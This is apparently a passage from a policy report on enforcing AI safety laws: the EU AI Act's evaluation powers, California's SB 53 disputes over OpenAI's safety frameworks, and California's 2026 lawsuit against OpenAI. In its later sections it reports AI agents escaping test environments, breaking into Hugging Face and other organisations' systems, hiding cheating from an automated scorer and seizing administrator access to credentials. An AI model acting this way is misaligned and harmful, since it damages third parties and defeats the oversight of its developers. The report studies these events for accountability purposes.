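- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of non-EU developers to appoint a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
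- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The article calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined under Article 101.

The first item does not include Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. The Commission must therefore evaluate a model before it can make the developer reduce a systemic risk, and cannot rely only on a worrying answer to a letter. Strangely, the text does not require an evaluation before a recall, which is far more drastic. If the Commission ordered a recall without testing the model, the developer would probably challenge it in court, and the Commission would then have to show without test results that the recall was necessary.

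A recall would also work better for models that a company runs on its own servers than for models whose weights it has published. In the first case, the company can cut off European customers. In the second, it can stop distributing the weights but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

Article 93 also allows settlements. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue, in which the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compared this with EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

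Such a settlement could make a model safer within weeks, while a contested fine might take years. But the settlement could also leave the public without a ruling on whether the developer's earlier statements were true. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks a binding commitment, if the measures do not work or if the risks change significantly. To find out whether any of this has happened, the Commission would again have to question the developer and test the model.

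The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate before using its strongest measures. The Next Web reported that President Trump had threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A New York Times investigation found that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the harm it might do to Europe if other countries did not follow (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

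### No evaluation so far

On 2 December 2026, Mätzler described the August information requests as a sign that the AI Office was actively enforcing the Act. Neither the Commission nor any developer appears to have announced an Article 92 evaluation by then. The law does not require an announcement, so an evaluation could have begun in private. But in late November the AI Office was still asking experts how in-depth evaluations should work, which suggests it had little experience running them.

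EU officials have had some access to models by agreement. They sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reported. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and nothing suggests that the Commission used Article 92 to get this access. The weakness of voluntary access is that the developer can choose when to grant it and on what terms. If the Commission has grounds for an evaluation, it can now set a deadline and fine a developer that misses it.

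### Staff and money

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply, reported by Pisonero Hernández, that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the office does other work, including supporting national regulators and promoting AI innovation in Europe, according to the European Commission.

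Press reports give slightly different staff numbers for the evaluation unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people at the end of July. Three days later McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. If they had all joined the evaluation unit, it would have roughly doubled in size, but the New York Times still put it at about 40 people in late September. The new recruits may work elsewhere in the office or may not have started by then.

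Some of them may be there to handle extra duties. In November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement of the Act and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

The AI Office has been slow to fill senior scientific posts. Its safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, who has worked on digital policy for two decades, took the job. The office still had no lead scientific adviser at that point (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

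The UK's AI Security Institute started with more money than the EU's AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) cited figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that put initial funding at £100 million (about $135 million) for the institute and €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the AI Office. These figures do not show what either body spends now. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, told Transformer that it could act like a start-up within government because it was free of much of the usual bureaucracy.

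Pour Demain wants at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, which would roughly quadruple the safety unit. It also found the office's projected budget inadequate, according to Lawfare. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported in September that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission for the same number of staff in an open letter. AI Founders expected that a team of 36 would have to enforce the law selectively and rely on complaints. A member of the European Parliament, writing in European Business Review, wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units because Virkkunen had promised about that many for the Digital Services Act.

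The Commission presents its capacity more favourably. In her reply, Virkkunen cited the safety staff's technical backgrounds and the support they get from ENISA. According to Cornelißen, the Commission's spokesman, Regnier, insisted in September that the Act was "fully enforced". Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, disagreed. Uuk relayed his view that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology.

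The existing team could probably carry out a few thorough evaluations a year, but probably couldn't check every major model. METR and Redwood needed three researchers for a single incident at one company, and more than 30 companies received information requests in August.

The 2026 AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, also added to the AI Office's workload, though it postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems. As Lawfare described the proposal in May, the office would become the only supervisor of AI systems built on their developer's own model. It would also supervise AI systems within very large online platforms. The Commission has since drafted procedural rules for this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission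 information.

These duties will take up staff time, but they could make it easier to check what developers report. The Commission can conduct interviews and inspections only when it acts as a market surveillance authority, and the omnibus puts it in that role for more products. This may explain McNeil's report that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. An interview would be more useful than a test of the model for finding out, for example, who saw the warning signs in May.

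## California's ban on misleading safety statements (SB 53)

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. It also forbids them to mislead people about how they manage that risk or whether they follow what they published. It does not give California the power to test an AI model or inspect a developer's records. The law took effect in January 2026. By September, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it with four model releases, and state officials had decided that the law did not require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported.

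### Who must publish what

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This threshold is ten times the EU's. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could therefore train a very powerful model and have only the lighter duties.

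| Rule | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of each new model's catastrophic risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes |
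| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Pay a civil penalty for breaking these rules | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

A frontier AI framework must cover ten topics, including the capabilities a developer would consider dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers. The legislature left the content to developers. A developer need only explain whether and how it assesses and manages these risks, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for legislators shortly before they passed the bill.

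A large developer must comply with the framework it has published, but it can change that framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken its framework, release a model under the weaker version and justify the change a few weeks later.

Developers publish results for individual models in a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. They send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

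Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This preserves evidence for a lawsuit, but the law does not give officials routine access to the full version.

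### What counts as misleading

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have put their framework into practice and are complying with it. Neither ban is limited to official documents, so a developer could violate them in a blog post or an interview.

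The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the bans cover. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A lie about how a chatbot affects teenagers would fall outside this definition, though other laws might cover it.

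A statement can concern the management of catastrophic risk even if no catastrophe has happened. A developer that claims its test environments reliably contain its most capable models is arguably describing how it manages the risk of a model evading control. The claim could then be unlawful even if the only known escape had done little damage.

SB 53 does not define "materially". In other areas of law, a fact is usually material if a reasonable person would consider it important when making a decision. A developer that reports 500 test questions when it used 490 has made a false statement, but probably not a material one. If a developer reports that outside experts tested its safeguards but omits that it later replaced the version they tested, the statement may be materially misleading even though it is literally true. The statute also does not specify whether a statement has to matter to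 the decisions of customers, officials or the public.

A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and a researcher later gets the model to do so. If the developer ran sound tests and believed the results, the exemption should apply. If it skipped the standard tests to meet a launch date, its staff may have believed the announcement, but it was not reasonable to rely on so little evidence. The ban can therefore cover careless statements as well as lies, much like the "intentionally or negligently" test in the EU's AI Act. SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith, but a defendant normally has to prove an exemption it relies on.

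The exemption applies only to statements, so a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined even if it honestly believed it was complying.

### What a violation costs

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A competitor or watchdog that spots a false statement can complain to the attorney general and the press, but cannot collect the penalty.

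SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. The attorney general might be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices against it, since SB 53 leaves other laws in place.

For the companies that can be fined, the maximum is low by European standards. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer with revenue just above $500 million is at least €15 million, more than 15 times California's limit, and the gap widens as revenue grows. SB 53 also does not explain how to count violations, so a false sentence repeated in three documents could be one violation or three.

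### How the bill was narrowed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and let the attorney general ask for unredacted safety records. If a model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

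Earlier versions of SB 53 kept some of this, including a maximum penalty of $10 million and mandatory independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments published in early September 2025 cut the penalty to $1 million, dropped the audits and added the good-faith exemption. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm. The attorney general lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommended changes each year, as Wiener told his colleagues in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters.

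The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that a developer could be fined $1 million for a "possible paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. The final law has no such grace period. Anthropic supported the bill. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that OpenAI opposed it and preferred a national policy, and that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

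The good-faith exemption is the easiest of these changes to defend. Without it, a developer could have been fined for an honest and careful forecast that turned out wrong, and its lawyers would have had good reason to keep forecasts out of system cards. Removing the audits weakened the ban more, because an auditor would have been one of the few people who could discover a false statement about what happened inside a company.

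### Staff

Before the bill passed, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, estimated that it would need eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists. Together with outside consultants, they would cost about $1.1 million in the first financial year and $2 million a year after that, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The department said it could not implement the law without extra funding.

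The estimate included time for reviewing incident reports, which the final law assigns to the Office of Emergency Services. So even with full funding, fewer than eight people might be working on false statements and developers' violations of their own frameworks. The EU's AI safety unit has about 40 staff and is widely considered too small.

The Office of Emergency Services has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. Developers recruit from the same small group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on the report and was one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group, is now at Anthropic.

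### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Ziosi. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began as a much tougher bill. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, and it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, which the state's attorney general can seek for false statements as well as missing reports. The maximum penalty for a first false statement is therefore no higher than in California, but the maximum for a repeated one is three times as high.

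### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as OpenAI's first launch treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and was treating it as high as a precaution.

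The Midas Project, a non-profit that had supported SB 53 and tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, argued that some of the safeguards were missing. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required additional protection for models with high cyber capability, in case the model acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier analysis, had described cybersecurity as the only category in the policy that triggered safeguards of this kind. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

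OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

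Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an older, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure the new one fell short. The group also thought OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release if they were unclear.

That last argument is strong because SB 53 makes it easy to change a framework. OpenAI could have added the words about autonomy, then published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Instead, it put its interpretation in a system card for a model it was already releasing, which made it look as though OpenAI was changing the rule to fit the product.

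If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI failed to follow its framework, and its good faith would be no defence. It would be harder to prove that OpenAI made a misleading statement. Someone who read only the system card's introduction would think that every required safeguard was active. But *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay for the Midas Project, notes that OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. A company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to include that acknowledgement.

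OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. If OpenAI had broken its framework, that claim could itself be a false statement about compliance, although OpenAI would argue that the claim was reasonable given the wording. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for the new laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI states that this document, not the Preparedness Framework, is its frontier AI framework under SB 53. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes three tiers of rising capability for most of these risks. A model in the top tier for loss of control, for example, would outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and could hide its behaviour from people who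 monitor it and read its reasoning.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards assigned the model to a tier or had sections matching the four risks, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with each release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that developers can choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

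OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with the law. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the summer's escapes had made most obvious.

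OpenAI's best defence is the wording of its framework. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never plainly promises to publish a tier for every model. It describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and its loss-of-control tiers as largely exploratory. Forlini describes a commitment to assign each model a tier in each category, which is firmer than what the text says.

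But the statute also requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results, and OpenAI cannot qualify this duty. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. If it did this for Astra, the law required it to publish a summary of the results. If it did not, it will have difficulty showing that it followed its framework. OpenAI could have met the duty in a report outside the system card, but it did not mention one in its reply to Forlini.

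The maximum penalty depends on how a court would count violations. Three releases might count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or as twelve if the court counted each of the four risks separately, with a maximum of $12 million. Even $12 million would be less than 0.002% of the $730 billion valuation of OpenAI that Gallagher cites.

In both disputes, the Midas Project used public documents to compare what OpenAI had promised in a framework with what the company reported in a system card. It needed no leak, test or access to the company. SB 53 is most useful for this kind of comparison, because a small non-profit can do it for every major release and the attorney general's few staff can start from the non-profit's work.

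Outsiders learn less from public documents when a developer is vague about which model it has released. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing safety evaluations applied, then added that it had done further evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. SB 53 requires a new report for a new or "substantially modified" model, but only Google could show which model Deep Think was running on that week.

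### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

The state's decision that the Hugging Face break-in needed no report follows largely from how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident". The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
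- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The first three do not apply, because nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth does not require any harm, and the state's conclusion about it is more open to question. The agents had been trying to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, and the exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply, since this test measured hacking skill. But deceiving a scorer is not clearly the same as getting around a developer's controls, and officials have a great deal of discretion in deciding what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk."

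Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 does not exempt research prototypes. A model can count as a frontier model even if it is never released, and incident reports must state whether the event involved internal use. The main obstacle to a report was therefore the amount of harm required. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener blamed Newsom's choice of the narrower law.

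On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

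This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May, unless the agents had also threatened another company's data. A duty to report only attacks on outsiders would mostly produce reports of attacks that the victims might discover anyway.

Newsom went further on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom wanted incident reports to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Newsom also asked how the state could require outside safety evaluators and independent verification of developers' frameworks, and said he might call a special session of the legislature.

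### Does the ban reward silence?

A developer can lower its risk of breaking its commitments under SB 53 by making fewer of them. Before SB 53, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher recounts that a week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. If a large developer did that today, the attorney general could seek a penalty, so a cautious lawyer would leave numbers out of the framework.

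Anthropic seems to have done something similar. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments, including one to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy, which it could do without breaking SB 53.

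A strict commitment can also give a developer a reason to interpret test results generously, if a bad result would force it to stop work. A legal penalty for ignoring the commitment adds to that reason. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had given in.

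SB 53 limits what a large developer can withhold by requiring it to address all ten topics, publish its risk assessments and explain its redactions. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers voluntary documents. For example, Anthropic may abandon its Responsible Scaling Policy at any time, but falsely claiming to still follow one of the policy's catastrophic-risk safeguards would be a misleading statement about how it manages that risk.

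These rules make it hard for developers to say nothing, but developers can still be vague. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the lack of fixed standards is a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know what the standards should be. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't want developers to write their own. She points to American financial reporting, where an expert body sets the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees that body. A minimum standard of that kind would remove much of the advantage of vagueness, since every framework would have to contain some commitments precise enough for others to tell whether the developer had broken them.

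### The lack of verification

The Office of Emergency Services can read the summaries that developers send, and the attorney general can use general California law to subpoena documents in an investigation. Neither has a right under SB 53 to run a model or send in experts. The Carnegie report is therefore generous in describing SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law under which government bodies can verify what the industry claims. Ziosi also wrote that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

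Defenders of the law can answer that officials have other ways to learn the truth. Anyone can compare public documents, as the Midas Project did, and SB 53 protects employees who report violations. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will also publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the summary will be anonymous, readers will not be able to match an incident to what a particular developer said about it.

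It is currently easier to catch a developer that leaves out a test result than one that publishes a false result, because comparing documents can expose only the omission. If OpenAI had published a low loss-of-control tier for Astra, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about, even if the tests behind it had been poor.

Audits would help with this, but Gallagher warns that they would accomplish little if the framework is weak. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its thin framework. Newsom's request for independent verification would therefore need to be accompanied by minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain.

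### Free speech and federal law

A developer could argue that SB 53 violates the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as people, by forcing the company to speak. In 1985 the US Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. A developer could say that its views on AI catastrophe are just as controversial. California would answer that a framework describes the company's own tests and safeguards, which are facts about how it makes its product.

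The ban on misleading statements is probably safer from a First Amendment challenge than the duty to publish, because the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. California's courts have interpreted commercial speech broadly. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, which would leave it open to a false-advertising claim. A developer's account of how it tests a model it sells looks similar. A chief executive's prediction about whether AI will kill millions of people is closer to opinion, and a court would be much less willing to let the state punish it.

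Federal law could also override SB 53. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but, as Gallagher noted, did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. The recommendation does not affect SB 53 unless Congress enacts it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

If federal rules for incident reports are at least as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow the federal rules instead. SB 53 has no equivalent provision for misleading statements. If Congress overrode only laws written specifically for AI, the attorney general would lose SB 53's two bans but could still use older laws against deceiving consumers.

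## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that the tests themselves endangered people. The state is suing under two general laws much older than SB 53. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says the state has singled it out.

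### From investigation to complaint

In 2025 Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed POLITICO's reporting. Around the start of September 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", and that he was also watching whether other AI companies comply with state laws on matters such as consumer protection and data security.

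Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced it the next day. The complaint refers to "subpoenas", so there was probably at least one more. Bonta sued about seven weeks later, exactly four months after Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in.

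### What an investigative subpoena can compel

Under California's Government Code, the attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas before suing anyone. He can use them to obtain documents and data and to make witnesses testify under oath, and he can also send written questions. He can direct these demands at anyone with relevant evidence, including a victim, a cloud company or a former employee. Article 91 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a narrower power, which applies only to developers and does not let officials question individual engineers.

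The attorney general doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing to investigate a company, and may do so simply to check that it is obeying the law. If the company objects to a demand for information, the courts ask whether he has authority to investigate the subject, whether the demand is clear enough to answer, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and it can ask a judge to narrow the demand or protect its trade secrets.

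Enforcement is slower than in the EU, where an incomplete answer would itself be grounds for a fine. If a company ignores a subpoena or answers only part of it, the state has to petition a court for an order to comply, and the company can be punished for contempt only if it disobeys that order. A developer can therefore gain weeks or months by sending an incomplete answer and waiting to see whether the state goes to court.

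### What OpenAI handed over

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. The state alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

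OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. It is hard to judge between these accounts without seeing the subpoenas' exact demands. Some of the redactions may have been justified, since messages to a hacked organisation could describe weaknesses in its systems.

The complaint alleges that, during the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time of the filing, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards allowed autonomous AI agents*, a summary of the complaint that Hetzscholdt generated with ChatGPT. If these figures are right, officials learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had publicly reported.

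The number 80 still comes from OpenAI, so it can include only incidents that the company noticed and classified as a loss of control. It also does not measure how many of those incidents harmed anyone. The state believes that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", but it has no independent record to check this against.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint lists earlier cases at the software service RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. In another case, agents allegedly gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says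 some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas before suing, but reports of the case mention no such petition. The lawsuit gives him another way to get the evidence through civil discovery, the stage before a trial when the two sides exchange evidence. He can demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. If OpenAI defies a judge's order to produce something, the judge can fine the company or treat a disputed fact as proved against it, which would make an incomplete answer much riskier for the company.

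### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and misleading advertising. It protects consumers as well as competitors.

"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning under this law than in everyday speech. The state has to show that a practice was likely to deceive members of the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive them, or that any particular person believed a statement and lost money as a result. An honest mistake can therefore break the law if it was likely to mislead people. SB 53, by contrast, exempts a statement made reasonably and in good faith.

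Bonta can sue on behalf of the public, but since 2004 private parties have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. This could be an obstacle for four advocacy groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, that filed a lawsuit four days before Bonta's. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX of breaking the same law.

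### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is something that harms people's health, or interferes with their use of property or public spaces, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A factory that pollutes a town's air is a typical example. California's Civil Code allows public officials to ask a court to "abate", or end, a nuisance.

To win the nuisance claim, the state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights. It does not have to show that OpenAI made a false statement, so the company could be liable even if it described its tests accurately. The state argues that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

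California courts have sometimes applied nuisance law well beyond smoke and noise. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 a California trial judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. The causal link is more direct in OpenAI's case, since its own agents broke into other organisations' computers.

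OpenAI has a better argument about timing. The attack on Hugging Face ended in July after about two and a half days, and the company says it has since strengthened its safeguards, so it could argue that nothing remains to abate. The other incidents are therefore important to the state, which cites them as evidence of a "continuing threat" from OpenAI's tests.

### The statements the state calls misleading

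In the introduction to its complaint, California attributes several safety assurances to OpenAI. The table lists each one with the state's evidence and a defence that OpenAI could plausibly raise.

| Alleged assurance | What the state sets against it | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources | The staff who saw early signs did not know how serious they were |
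| OpenAI had robust monitoring of its models | OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only days later, after hearing from Hugging Face | OpenAI did monitor much of its internal work |
| Its test environments were secure enough to keep models from breaking out | OpenAI used a flawed test environment and lost control of agents more than 80 times | The agents exploited software flaws that nobody had previously reported |
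| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments and did not follow its own internal policies | Developers often remove safeguards to measure what a model can do |

The outcome will depend heavily on OpenAI's exact words. Courts tend to find that no reasonable person would rely on a general boast, such as a company's claim that it takes safety seriously. But a statement that staff watch every test is a factual claim that a judge can check against the company's records.

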